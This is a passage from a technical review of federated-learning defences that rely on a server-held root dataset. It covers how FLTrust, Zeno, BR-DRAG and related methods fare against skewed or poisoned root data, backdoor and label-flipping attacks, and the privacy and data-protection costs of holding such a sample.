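On CIFAR-10, the model failed when the share of root examples from one class was 0.8, even though every client was honest. One likely reason is that the server update mostly pushes the model toward predicting the dominant class, and FLTrust gives the most weight to clients whose updates do the same. The results on MNIST fit this explanation. When all the root examples came from one class and there was no attack, the error was 0.34 with IID clients but 0.80 on the non-IID split. In that split, some clients have far more examples of that class than others and can receive most of the weight.

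The root dataset's small size may also have contributed. At a share of 0.8, the other nine classes have only 20 examples in total, about two each. Cao and colleagues varied the dataset's size only when it was balanced, so they did not test whether a larger dataset with the same skew would have worked.

### Where the server's data came from

This experiment changed only the class proportions. Cao and colleagues took all their root examples from the clients' clean training data and removed them from the clients' datasets. Even in the skewed root datasets, the images came from the same source as the clients' images and had equally reliable labels.

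A real provider could draw such a sample only by collecting data from its clients. Cao and colleagues suggest that the provider create its own data instead. For example, Google has its employees type on its keyboard to produce root data for next-word prediction. But employees may write about different things from the general public, and none of the FLTrust experiments tests a difference of this kind. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root data are poisoned, which could happen if the provider gathers them from the internet or an insider tampers with them.

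Zeno's guarantee for clients with different data rules out a mismatch, since Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training dataset. Some error remains even then. With $m$ clients, of which $q$ are faulty and the server drops $b$ per round, the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{b}{m} + \frac{b^2(m-q)}{m^2(m-b)}$$

When clients have identically distributed data and the server knows that $q$ of the $m$ clients are faulty, the error that remains after long training is of order $1/(m-q)$, which approaches zero as more honest clients join. The term $b/m$, where $b$ is the number of clients the server drops, stays at 0.2 however many clients there are if the server always drops a fifth of them. This makes sense because the dropped clients may hold data that no other client has.

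If the sample lacked children, the guarantee would not apply. The test loss would estimate the wrong quantity, and a larger test batch would only make that estimate more precise.

### Synthetic letters and photographs from another collection

A more realistic test uses server data that never belonged to the clients' pool. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) created two such datasets of 900 examples each.

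For EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, the server held characters generated in a cursive computer font, with 20 images for each of 45 classes, at five angles and in four sizes. Many EMNIST classes combine the capital and lower-case forms of a letter, but the synthetic data included only one of the two. For CIFAR-10, the server held photographs from another collection, STL-10, with 100 images for each of nine classes and none for the tenth, frogs. Training on the server's data alone gave an accuracy of at most about 22% in either case.

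The server uses its data to filter updates and also to train the model. Each round has four steps:

1. It filters the clients' updates.
2. It takes the geometric median of those that remain.
3. It shortens the result if it exceeds a fixed length.
4. It trains the resulting model on its own data for two passes, with a weight $\gamma$ on its loss.

Mai and colleagues compared two filters. The angle filter drops updates that point more than 90 degrees away from the direction that lowers the server's loss. The loss filter computes the approximate score from Zeno++ without first rescaling the updates, then drops the lowest-scoring half each round.

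The experiments used 450 clients for EMNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 20 taking part in each round. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1. The other half trained on labels shifted by one class. The table gives accuracy in per cent by share of malicious clients, for the more heterogeneous of two data splits. Where the server trained on its own data, $\gamma$ was 0.1.

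| Method | EMNIST, 0% | EMNIST, 30% | EMNIST, 60% | CIFAR-10, 0% | CIFAR-10, 30% | CIFAR-10, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median only | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.8 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| Angle filter | 83.5 | 69.1 | 14.3 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 11.1 |
| Loss filter | 84.1 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 67.4 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| Server training | 84.9 | 81.7 | 7.8 | 71.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| Angle filter and server training | 84.1 | 82.6 | 37.7 | 68.7 | 61.8 | 16.1 |
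| Loss filter and server training | 83.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

With 60% malicious clients, the loss filter and server training together reached 77.3% accuracy on EMNIST and 44.6% on CIFAR-10, though neither method helped much alone. Both results are well above the 22% from training on the server's data alone, so the honest clients contributed a great deal even though they were outnumbered.

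The arithmetic of the loss filter helps to explain this. On average, 12 of the 20 clients in a round are malicious. If the server ranks their updates perfectly and drops the worst half, about eight honest and two malicious updates remain, and the geometric median works when most updates are honest. The server's data therefore only have to be good enough to rank most reversed or mislabelled updates below honest ones, which is much easier than teaching a model to recognise letters.

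The filters also reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with no attackers, the angle filter alone lowered it from 71.4% to 61.9%. With 30% malicious clients, the filter lowered it from 61.4% to 43.6%, a larger drop than the attack itself had caused. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing honest updates, since the geometric median can already cope with a minority of attackers. Server training made up for most of the loss.

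The geometric median was important to the defence. In CIFAR-10 tests with 30% malicious clients and no server training, replacing it with a plain average reduced accuracy to about 11–12%.

### When server training stops the model from improving

Giving more weight to the server's data can lower accuracy. On the less heterogeneous EMNIST split, the angle filter with $\gamma = 0.1$ reached 85.0% accuracy without attackers. With $\gamma = 1$, accuracy fell to 61.1% without attackers and to 35.6% with 30% malicious clients. Mai and colleagues explain that the model had settled in a local minimum of the server's loss, where the filter rejected the clients' updates and learning stopped.

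For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and the clients' loss is $w^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, while the server's loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, with its minimum at 1. At $w = 10$ the clients' gradient is 10 and the server's is 9, so they agree on the direction. Between 0 and 1 the clients' gradient is positive and the server's is negative, so the angle filter rejects every honest update. A model that starts at 10 therefore stops near the server's optimum and never reaches the clients'.

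The example also shows that a mismatch matters more as training goes on. At first, gradients computed on almost any relevant data point in a useful direction. Near the end, the clients' average gradient is close to zero, so the server's gradient comes mostly from the mismatch. The loss filter always keeps half of the updates, so training doesn't stop completely, but it may keep the wrong half.

The right weight for the server's data depended on the task. With 60% malicious clients on the same EMNIST split, the loss filter reached 20.7% with $\gamma = 0.05$ and 79.9% with $\gamma = 0.2$. On the less heterogeneous CIFAR-10 split, the smaller value did better, reaching 53.6% compared with 42.7% for the larger. A server under attack cannot try several values and measure the results on the clients' data, though Mai and colleagues consider the method easy to tune because a range of values worked.

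These experiments show that small and visibly wrong datasets can help against crude attacks, but none of the malicious clients tried to exploit the gaps in the server's data. Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how well the models recognised frogs or the letter forms that the server lacked.

### Missing classes, corrupted examples and lopsided samples

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG, which shifts clients' updates towards the server's, with several kinds of flawed root data. Accuracy fell when they removed three classes from the 3,000 root examples or corrupted up to 10% of the examples. With three classes missing, BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust with a complete root dataset, and with 5% of the examples corrupted, it did about as well as FLTrust with clean ones. These comparisons depend on the same doubtful FLTrust baseline as the paper's other results.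 The severity of the missing-class test is also unclear, because the main text names CIFAR-100 and the figure's caption names CIFAR-10, so the missing classes were either 3% or 30% of all classes.

In the hospital example with an adult-only sample, BR-DRAG would move the children's parameter by 0.055, about five times as far as FLTrust. This supports Xiao and colleagues' argument that bending an unusual update preserves more of its information than discounting it. However, if the tenth client were malicious and sent $(0.1, -1)$, BR-DRAG would move the parameter just as far in the wrong direction. Tolerating unusual honest clients more also makes a method more vulnerable to attackers who target parameters that the server's data don't cover.

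Another approach is to make honest updates less unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, note that when the root data differ from the clients' data, the server update moves away from honest ones, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. In their method, an outside auditor holds the root data. During client training, a penalty keeps each client's model close to the shared one, and a correction offsets the client's drift in earlier rounds. The auditor then scores each update on only 30% of its parameters, favouring those that are large or differ most from other clients' values. This may make honest updates easier to recognise, but it gives the auditor no information about groups missing from the root data.

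The choice of root data also made that study's comparison unfair. Zhang and colleagues divided the training data unevenly into 101 parts, one for each of 100 clients and one for the auditor. In their example from CIFAR-10, the auditor received 382 images, 79% of them from a single class. They describe this sample as statistically consistent with the clients' data, but it resembles one typical client's data rather than the pooled data. In an earlier test on CIFAR-10, FLTrust failed even without attackers when 80% of its 100 root examples came from one class. The comparison therefore shows little about how FLTrust would perform with the more balanced sample it needs.

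Few studies directly measure harm to minority clients. The experiments on FLTrust, BR-DRAG and server learning report performance over all the test data, and a loss confined to a small group hardly affects that figure. Malkani's hospital study looked at individual clients and found that some rules discounted the small Swiss hospital, but those rules used no server data. A similar test of FLTrust or Zeno would measure how the defence changes each client's accuracy, both when the server's sample includes that client's kind of data and when it doesn't.

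## Attacks that a clean sample does not reveal

A server's sample can match the clients' data perfectly and still miss some attacks. A backdoor changes the model's outputs only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored model can pass a test on clean examples.

### Why more clean data does not help

Suppose a model computes its score for one class as

$$h_w(x) + \tau z(x)$$

where $z(x)$ is 1 if the input has the trigger and 0 otherwise. Every clean example has $z = 0$, so changing $\tau$ affects neither the model's answers on clean data nor its loss. If a malicious client improves $w$ as an honest client would and also raises $\tau$, its update does as well in Zeno's loss test as an honest one, apart from the small penalty for length. The server update is zero in the direction of $\tau$, so it contains no information about which way $\tau$ should move. A million clean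 images would give the same result as a hundred.

Real networks have no separate parameter for a trigger, and learning one can disturb ordinary predictions a little, which gives the server a weak signal. But an update computed mostly from clean data still points largely in the same direction as an honest one. Let $c$ be the update that a client's clean examples would produce alone and $b$ the update from its triggered examples, and suppose $b$ is at right angles to $c$. If 20% of the examples have the trigger, the client's update is roughly $0.8c + 0.2b$. When $b$ and $c$ are equally long, its cosine similarity with $c$ is 0.97, compared with 1 for an honest client. Once the model fits ordinary data well, $c$ is short, and if $b$ is five times as long, the similarity falls to 0.62. A clean sample should therefore distinguish the malicious client from the honest one better at that stage, but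 FLTrust accepts both updates in either case because both scores are positive.

### FLTrust's record against scaled backdoors

FLTrust has nevertheless stopped some backdoors. In the main tests by Cao and colleagues, the scaled backdoor attack succeeded on at most 3% of targeted inputs. On the non-IID split of MNIST, its success rate stayed close to zero with up to 95% of clients malicious. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) repeated the attack against FLTrust and measured success rates of 0.4% on MNIST, zero on Fashion-MNIST and 0.6% on CIFAR-10.

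This attack depends on very long updates, and it ruined the model when Cao and colleagues removed FLTrust's rescaling step. With rescaling, its success rate stayed at or below 6% even when 80% of the root examples came from one class, although at that level of bias the CIFAR-10 model had stopped working for other reasons. The protection seems to depend more on rescaling than on what the root examples contain. Clean data can sometimes reveal the attack, since on CIFAR-10 it raised the undefended model's ordinary error to 0.90. These results are weaker evidence about backdoored updates of normal length.

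### Trust scores in a fine-tuning study

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust against clients that poison their data but otherwise train as instructed. They first trained an image network centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as circles and donuts, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only its final layer for 50 rounds. Each malicious client added a trigger to 20% of its sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts. The server kept 1,000 images from the central training stage as its root dataset.

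The table gives the average trust scores, the malicious clients' share of the total weight, and the share of triggered sketches that the final model classified as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Honest trust | Malicious trust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
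| 3 of 10 | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | – | 0.250 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Across all runs, including those with flipped labels, malicious clients averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, while the average for honest clients was never below 0.38 or above 0.43. Every client had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Even so, the backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 4% with up to half the clients malicious, and rose above that only when all were. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested no share between half and all, so the share at which the protection fails is unknown.

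The provider would not have detected the backdoor by checking ordinary accuracy, which under FedAvg fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, even when the backdoor worked on more than half of the triggered sketches.

### What reweighting does that filtering does not

A filter has to accept or reject each update as a whole. If the server had rejected only updates with a score of zero and weighted the rest equally, it would have accepted every client, and five malicious clients would have had half the weight. A cut-off between 0.3 and 0.38 might have separated the two groups, but the server could not have known where to set it. Because these scores are averages, a fixed cut-off could still have misjudged some clients in some rounds.

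Reweighting needs no cut-off. With five clients in each group, the average scores give the malicious ones a share of about

$$\frac{0.159}{0.159+0.429} \approx 27\%$$

which is close to the measured 26.6%. The server still learns something from the clean part of their updates, while the honest clients have nearly three quarters of the weight. When every client is malicious, this advantage disappears, because dividing by the total trust restores their full weight.

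With half of the clients malicious, FLTrust roughly halved their weight but cut the backdoor's success rate to about an eighth. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to rescaling. But when all ten clients were malicious, rescaling and reweighting together lowered the success rate only from 54.7% to 50.2%, so slower training in general explains little of the difference. Rescaling may matter more in mixed groups, where it removes any advantage malicious clients have from sending longer updates. The success rate also fell more than the weight because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a weaker push towards "donut" often leaves the answer unchanged.

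These results warrant caution. With half of the clients malicious, the success rate under FLTrust was still rising, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. Each configuration ran only once, and the root data came from the same source as the test data. Freezing most of the network also made the attack harder, because the final layer could learn the trigger only through features that the network already computed. The attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. Later attacks designed against similarity scores have succeeded, as *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) reports.

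### When the trigger is strong

FLTrust did much worse in some of the tests in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026). The clients trained a network to classify computer traffic as harmless or as one of various kinds of intrusion. In the main tests, up to two of the ten clients were malicious. These clients reversed their updates to damage the model and also planted a backdoor that made intrusions with a trigger look harmless. The server had at least 1,024 clean records, none belonging to a client, and Tusar and Sazid ran each configuration six times.

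On the first of three datasets, FLTrust used clean records to raise the macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common classes equally, from 0.30 to 0.63. But the backdoor still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence.

On one of the other two datasets, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 58.6%. On the other, the backdoor succeeded almost every time under every defence but only 33% of the time without one. Tusar and Sazid attribute the lower figure to the undefended model being a poor classifier, so it does not mean that averaging without a defence is safer.

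The backdoor's success depended heavily on the strength of the trigger, meaning how much it changes the traffic data. Tusar and Sazid varied this strength on the first dataset and compared FLTrust with their own method, RepGuard, which scores each client's model by its accuracy, outputs and internal features on clean records. With a weak trigger, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. With a trigger four times as strong, it succeeded almost every time in all three cases. Macro-F1, which measures ordinary performance, stayed about the same throughout.

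Tusar and Sazid then gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger, so the server could add it to clean records and check whether a client's model changed its answer. This lowered the attack's success rate from 49% to 12% without reducing ordinary performance. The server had lacked the trigger, which more clean records would not have revealed. Since a real server does not know the trigger, Tusar and Sazid treat the 12% only as a best case. They also argue that earlier defences of this kind achieved near-zero success rates by relying on such knowledge. That criticism does not apply to FLTrust, which does not use the trigger.

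The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points around the 49% average. An early comparison based on three runs also suggested a large advantage for Tusar and Sazid's methods on one dataset, but that advantage did not persist with six runs. This variation is another reason to be cautious about the fine-tuning study's results, which come from single runs.

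Backdoor success rates against FLTrust range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because the tests differ. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that published backdoor studies differ in the number of attackers, the rounds in which they attack and the share of examples they poison. They also found errors in the code for several attacks. A low success rate in one study is therefore weak evidence that backdoors will fail with a different model or trigger.

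### Wrong labels that agree with one another

Flipped labels should be easier to detect than a backdoor because flipped labels change the model's answers on ordinary inputs. But Rassou and Gonzalez found that they still cause problems for trust scores in FoggyTrust, a version of FLTrust for clients that fall into groups with similar data.

FoggyTrust gives each group its own intermediate server and root dataset. Each intermediate server runs FLTrust within its group, and a central server then merges the groups' results without trust scores. For CIFAR-10, Rassou and Gonzalez used ten groups of ten clients, with 100 root examples per group. They tried three ways of merging. The table gives accuracy. In the rows with an attack, 20% of clients were malicious.

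| Attack on CIFAR-10 | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 53.8–55.0% |
| Tuned to Krum | 32.1% | 48.4–49.6% |
| Tuned to trimmed mean | 32.6% | 46.7–52.3% |
| Label-flipping | 52.8% | 50.0–51.7% |

More closely matched root data helped a lot against the two attacks on update direction, but FLTrust outperformed every version of FoggyTrust under label-flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez explain that gradients from wrongly labelled data are mathematically plausible and consistent with one another. They add that a group of ten leaves less room for error than a group of 100. If 20 malicious clients are spread at random over ten groups, about one group in ten will have four or more of them.

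On Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging was the most accurate method under label-flipping, at 89.4% compared with 88.1% for FLTrust and 87.8% for FoggyTrust. Averaging reached 88.9% with no attack, so the flipped labels did no measurable harm. Either the defences themselves reduced accuracy, or the gap is noise between runs.

The CIFAR-10 results also differ from the original ones, with FLTrust reaching 53% accuracy without an attack, compared with 82% in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The attack tuned to Krum lowered its accuracy by 21 points, though it had no effect in the original experiments. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that the original experiments used an undisclosed starting point or preprocessing step. FoggyTrust also had ten times as many root examples in total as FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead divided 100 root examples among its ten groups on MNIST, its accuracy without an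 attack fell from 96% to 79%.

The number of malicious clients does not reliably predict the damage from flipped labels. In the fine-tuning study, malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. Under FedAvg, three clients that held 64% of the circles made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles, while five clients that held 21% had no effect. FLTrust reduced the error caused by the three clients to 0.8%. When all ten clients flipped their labels, the model misclassified 97.8% of circles with or without FLTrust.

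### When the server's own data are poisoned

All these defences assume that the auxiliary dataset is clean. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider or data from the internet poisons this dataset.

Poisoned root data can reverse the ranking of clients. In the earlier example, with $b$ five times as long as $c$, a clean root dataset gives the honest client a trust score of 1 and the malicious one 0.62. If 10% of the root examples have the same trigger and false label, the server update becomes $0.9c + 0.1b$. The honest client's score falls to 0.87 and the malicious client's rises to 0.93, so FLTrust gives the malicious update more weight than the honest one.

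The problem is different for Zeno because it draws only a few examples per round. If 5% of the server's pool is poisoned, a draw of four includes at least one poisoned example about 19% of the time. In those rounds, at least a quarter of the test batch is poisoned.

Cao and colleagues suggest having employees create the root dataset. This avoids poisoned data from the internet, but a dishonest employee could still poison the dataset. As a possible extension, the researchers propose dividing the dataset by level of trust and giving the more trusted parts more influence.

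Direct measurements are scarce. Apart from Xiao and colleagues' test of BR-DRAG with corrupted root examples, the closest is in *De-Pois* (2021), which is from outside federated learning and describes a defence that uses a trusted dataset to find poisoned examples in a training set. When the trusted data also contained poisoned examples, the defence's accuracy and F1 score fell by 10% on average across three datasets. Because this defence judges individual examples, the figure does not predict how much FLTrust's performance would fall.

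## Does holding a sample defeat the purpose of federated learning?

Even a clean and well-matched sample faces a more basic objection. Federated learning is meant to spare the server from holding users' data, and these defences require it to hold some. The argument has three premises:

1. Providers use federated learning because the server should not or cannot collect users' data.
2. The server's check works only if its data resemble the users' data.
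3. For the tasks that matter most, such data are personal.

If all three are true, the servers that most need federated learning may be unable to run the check.

Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise earlier defences, arguing that privacy concerns and regulation make a root dataset hard to build because the server cannot take samples directly from users' devices. The outside auditor in their own method would also need a source for the data.

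Xiao and colleagues reply that BR-DRAG's root dataset is a small, separate set, "not a centralized collection of the clients' private local data". The provider could build it from samples it already has, data an institution owns, or examples that people contribute with explicit consent. This answers the objection that the server is collecting its clients' data again, but the second premise still applies, because the examples must resemble the clients' private data and so, for many tasks, will be someone's private data too.

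### Other reasons to leave data with the clients

Privacy is not the only reason to federate, so the first premise is too narrow. *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), which announced Google's test of the method on its Gboard keyboard, also lists better models, faster responses and lower power consumption. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (Suliman, Leith and Halimi, 2023) adds access to data that would otherwise be unavailable. Federating can also save bandwidth. If a hospital has 10 terabytes of scans and downloads and uploads a 100-megabyte model in each of 500 rounds, it transfers about 100 gigabytes in total, a hundredth of the size of the scans. Sending the server 100 scans would hardly affect that saving.

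When privacy is the reason a server cannot collect user data, holding a sample defeats the purpose of federated learning only if the server is not allowed to hold anyone's data of that kind. A provider that cannot collect the messages of a billion users may still be able to collect messages from a hundred volunteers.

Suliman and colleagues question the first premise for a different reason. Clients must already trust the server to follow the protocol, to choose a model that does not expose their data, and to include enough genuine clients in each round. They ask why clients that trust the server this much should not send it their raw data, for it to hold in memory and delete immediately after use. This would also help against poisoning, because the server would compute the updates itself. A malicious client could still corrupt its data but could no longer write a harmful update directly.

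However, a provider building a sample needs raw data only from the people in it, rather than from every user. All other users keep whatever protection federated learning gives them.

### How much data, and from how many people

The main reply to the argument is that a provider with enough data to judge updates can still need federated learning, because that sample is far too small to replace what the clients hold. For instance, training on FLTrust's root dataset alone gave a much worse model than training with the clients.

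How small the sample is depends on the task. The table compares the sizes of the root datasets and the training data in experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| Experiment | Root examples | Share of all training data | Compared with an average client's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, MNIST | 100 | 0.2% | One sixth |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.2% | One fifth |
| FLTrust, phone movement data | 100 | 1.3% | Two fifths |
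| FLTrust, images of cancer tissue | 100 | 2.5% | About equal |
| BR-DRAG, CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 6% | 2.4 times as much |

Xiao and colleagues describe their 3,000 examples as consistent with typical choices such as FLTrust's, but FLTrust's default is 100. In the medical test, even FLTrust's server held as much data as a typical client.

For privacy, the number of people in the sample matters as well as the number of examples. The phone data came from 30 people. If the server draws 100 examples at random, the expected number of people it misses is

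$$30\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{100} \approx 1$$

so a sample with 1.3% of the data includes something from about 29 of the 30 people. The server could take all 100 examples from one person instead, but the sample would then represent only that person's way of moving. With millions of users, 100 people would be a tiny fraction of the total, and this problem would largely disappear.

### Handwritten digits and rare diseases

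The provider can easily create a sample for digit recognition. Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label some digits. Ten employees who each wrote the digits from 0 to 9 once would produce 100 labelled images in a few minutes, with little loss of privacy. The third premise is false here, so the argument fails. But because the data is so easy to collect, digit recognition hardly needs federated learning. Success on MNIST shows that a sample can help to judge updates, but not that a provider could obtain one for a sensitive task.

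Rare diseases are the opposite case, because one hospital may have too few patients with a particular disease to train a model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this problem in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), written with the Spanish data-protection agency. It describes a brain-tumour project in which the disease, tissue preparation and staining all varied, so no single location had enough data. This variation also makes a root dataset hard to build. Slides from one hospital would show only its own preparation and staining methods, so the server might give low scores to honest hospitals that use other methods.

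Suppose eight hospitals have 30 patients each. A root dataset of 100 patients would give the server 42% of the records that the hospitals had adopted federated learning to avoid sharing. The server could instead collect three patients' records from each hospital, for a total of 24, but Cao and colleagues tested no root dataset smaller than 50 examples. A specialist would also have to check the labels. If the disease is rare, a record may be easy to trace to a particular patient.

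If the coordinator were one of the hospitals, it could use its own patients' records instead of collecting new data, though it would still need a legal basis to use them for this purpose. But it would then judge every other hospital against its own patients.

The argument is therefore strong for rare diseases and weak for digit recognition. Keyboard prediction falls in between, because employees can easily produce text but it may not resemble the public's messages, which are often private.

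### What Google has disclosed about Gboard

Cao and colleagues state that Google employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset. If so, a major provider has already solved the problem. But the source they cite, the 2017 announcement by McMahan and Ramage, does not support the claim, since it mentions neither employees typing nor a root dataset. It describes phones that store what the user was doing when Gboard suggested a search and whether the user tapped the suggestion, then train on this history and send encrypted updates. Google may still have collected text from its employees.

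Google's later publications also emphasise that users' data stay on their phones. In *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which covers Gboard's search suggestions, the server receives only short-lived updates. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) and Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) both describe raw data as staying on users' devices. The 2022 publication also lists other uses of federated learning, including emoji suggestions, replies in Google Messages and detection of the phrase "Hey Google". These statements are about ordinary users' data, so they don't rule out a separate sample from employees or volunteers, but they are not evidence that one exists.

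A newer Gboard system uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of hardware that protect data during processing. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a live test of an English language model trained this way. The test measured privacy by zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where a lower number means a stronger guarantee. The new model scored 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous one, with no significant change in how fast people typed or how often they corrected Gboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. These figures show stronger privacy protection, but not whether Google checks updates against a sample of its own.

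In 2023, Suliman and colleagues examined the network traffic of an Android phone running Gboard. They found that the phone sent information that could identify the device and its user. The protocol also let the server send the phone a small program to run on a local dataset and receive the result without aggregating it with other phones' results. They did not show that Google used this to read anyone's text, but their findings suggest that when a keyboard provider "cannot collect" data, its own policy prevents it more than any technical limit does. Such a policy can allow a sample from volunteers while ruling out collection from everyone else.

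### Does consent make the sample less representative?

Asking for consent changes who is in the sample if some groups agree more often than others. Let $\pi_c$ be group $c$'s share of all users and $a_c$ the fraction of that group who agree. The group's share of the sample is then

$$\rho_c = \frac{\pi_c\,a_c}{\sum_j \pi_j\,a_j}$$

Suppose children are 10% of patients, 40% of adults agree to take part, and parents agree for 10% of the children. Only 2.7% of the sample will be children. A sample of 100 patients would include about three children, with a 6% chance of including none. Inviting more people does not change the expected share, because only the ratio between the groups' consent rates matters.

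In the earlier example with nine adult hospitals and one children's hospital, relying on consent would worsen the children's hospital's existing disadvantage. This sample would give it 1.4% of FLTrust's total weight, down from 2.3% with the correct share of children.

Skew from consent is less likely to make FLTrust fail altogether. FLTrust tolerated a root dataset in which 40% of the examples came from one of ten classes. For a class to rise from 10% to 40% of the sample, its members would have to agree six times as often as everyone else. For it to reach 60%, a level at which attacks did severe damage in most of the tests, they would have to agree 13.5 times as often. These ratios apply only to skewed class proportions.

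A provider can correct the mix of people in its sample by recruiting until each group has the right share, unless it does not know that a group exists or nobody in the group agrees to take part. Even a sample with the right mix of people can lack the right kinds of text, because participants may leave out their most private messages, and employees may type differently when they know that colleagues will read the text.

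### What protects the people in the sample?

People in the sample lose the main protection of federated learning, since the provider holds their data in readable form and its staff may need to check the labels. The EDPS notes that, without central storage, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data used in training. A breach of the provider's server, however, could expose the whole sample. The provider can encrypt the sample and restrict access to it, but FLTrust reuses the same root dataset for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds, so the provider cannot delete it until training ends.

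Outsiders have less to work with. FLTrust does not add the server update to the model, so the root data affect the model only through the trust scores and the length of the rescaled updates. Even so, the scores could in principle reveal who is in the sample. An attacker who suspects that it contains a particular record could compute the gradient on that record and send the corresponding update. Suppose the server averages a batch of $B$ root examples whose gradients have equal length and point at right angles to one another. If the record is in the batch, its cosine similarity with the server's gradient is

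$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}}$$

and otherwise it is zero. With FLTrust's batch of 32, the difference is 0.18. In practice, gradients overlap, so the two cases would be harder to distinguish. Clients also do not receive their scores and would have to infer them from changes in the model, which other clients affect too. Publishing the scores, for example to explain why a client had little influence, would make the attack easier. Cao and colleagues did not measure this risk.

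BR-DRAG exposes the server's sample more directly. In each round, the server sends the selected clients its own update along with the model, though they don't need it because the server adjusts their updates itself. Any malicious client in the round therefore receives an update computed on at most 50 root examples (five steps with ten examples each), which is the kind of information gradient inversion starts from.

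An attack on Gboard's next-word model, which Suliman and colleagues describe, shows what this could reveal. The model's last layer has one adjustable number, or bias, for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. The gradient for word $i$'s bias is

$$\sum_t \left(p_i^{(t)} - \mathbf{1}[c_t = i]\right)$$

where $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability the model gives to word $i$ at position $t$, $c_t$ is the word the user actually typed there, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Probabilities are never negative, so the sum can be negative only if the user typed word $i$. If BR-DRAG trained such a model on text from volunteers, a malicious client could use the server update to list many of the words they had typed. The server can prevent this by not sending the update to clients.

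When a method also trains on the server's data, as BR-DRAG does, the finished model can reveal information about the sample. The EDPS warns that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model or work out whether that data included a particular record.

Differential privacy would limit leaks through the scores and the model, but it is hard to provide with a small sample. Suppose the server caps the length of each example's gradient at $C$, averages $N_A$ of them, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC/N_A$ to every parameter. Over $T$ rounds, the zCDP figure is

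$$\frac{T}{2z^2}$$

To match the new Gboard model's 0.215 over 2,000 rounds, $z$ must be about 68. With 100 root examples, the noise along any client's direction would then have a standard deviation of $0.68C$. The signal is at most $C$ and usually much smaller, so the trust scores would be mostly noise. With 3,000 examples, the standard deviation would be only $0.023C$, so the scores might still be useful, although the server would need another way to set the length of the updates. Stronger protection for each person would therefore require data from more people. More efficient ways of adding noise could reduce the number needed, but the provider would still see the raw sample.

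### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, meaning that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. In a note describing the technology, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers federated learning helpful here because clients send updates instead of their records. It also warns against assuming that updates or models are anonymous and recommends assessing each case separately. The note is not a statement of EDPS policy.

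The EDPS lists three places where federated learning may involve personal data: on the clients' devices, in the updates they exchange, and in the models. A sample on the server would be a fourth. Yet one of the quality checks in the same note may need such a sample. In this check, the server adds a client's model to the shared model and tests whether the result improves, much as Zeno does. The EDPS does not specify whose data to use. The server could use its own or ask other clients to run the test on theirs, but some of those clients might be malicious.

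Under the GDPR, people's consent can provide a legal basis for the sample, but they must agree freely and be able to withdraw later. Employees may feel unable to refuse their employer, which makes their consent harder to rely on. If someone withdraws, the server can remove that person's examples before the next round, but scores based on them in earlier rounds will already have influenced the model. Health records have additional protection, and explicit consent is one of the exceptions that allow their use.

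Even with consent, the provider has to justify the amount of data it collects. FLTrust's experiments make collecting 100 examples easier to defend than collecting 3,000. If public or generated data worked equally well, the provider would find it hard to argue that it needed personal records.

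## Inspecting each update when updates are meant to be hidden

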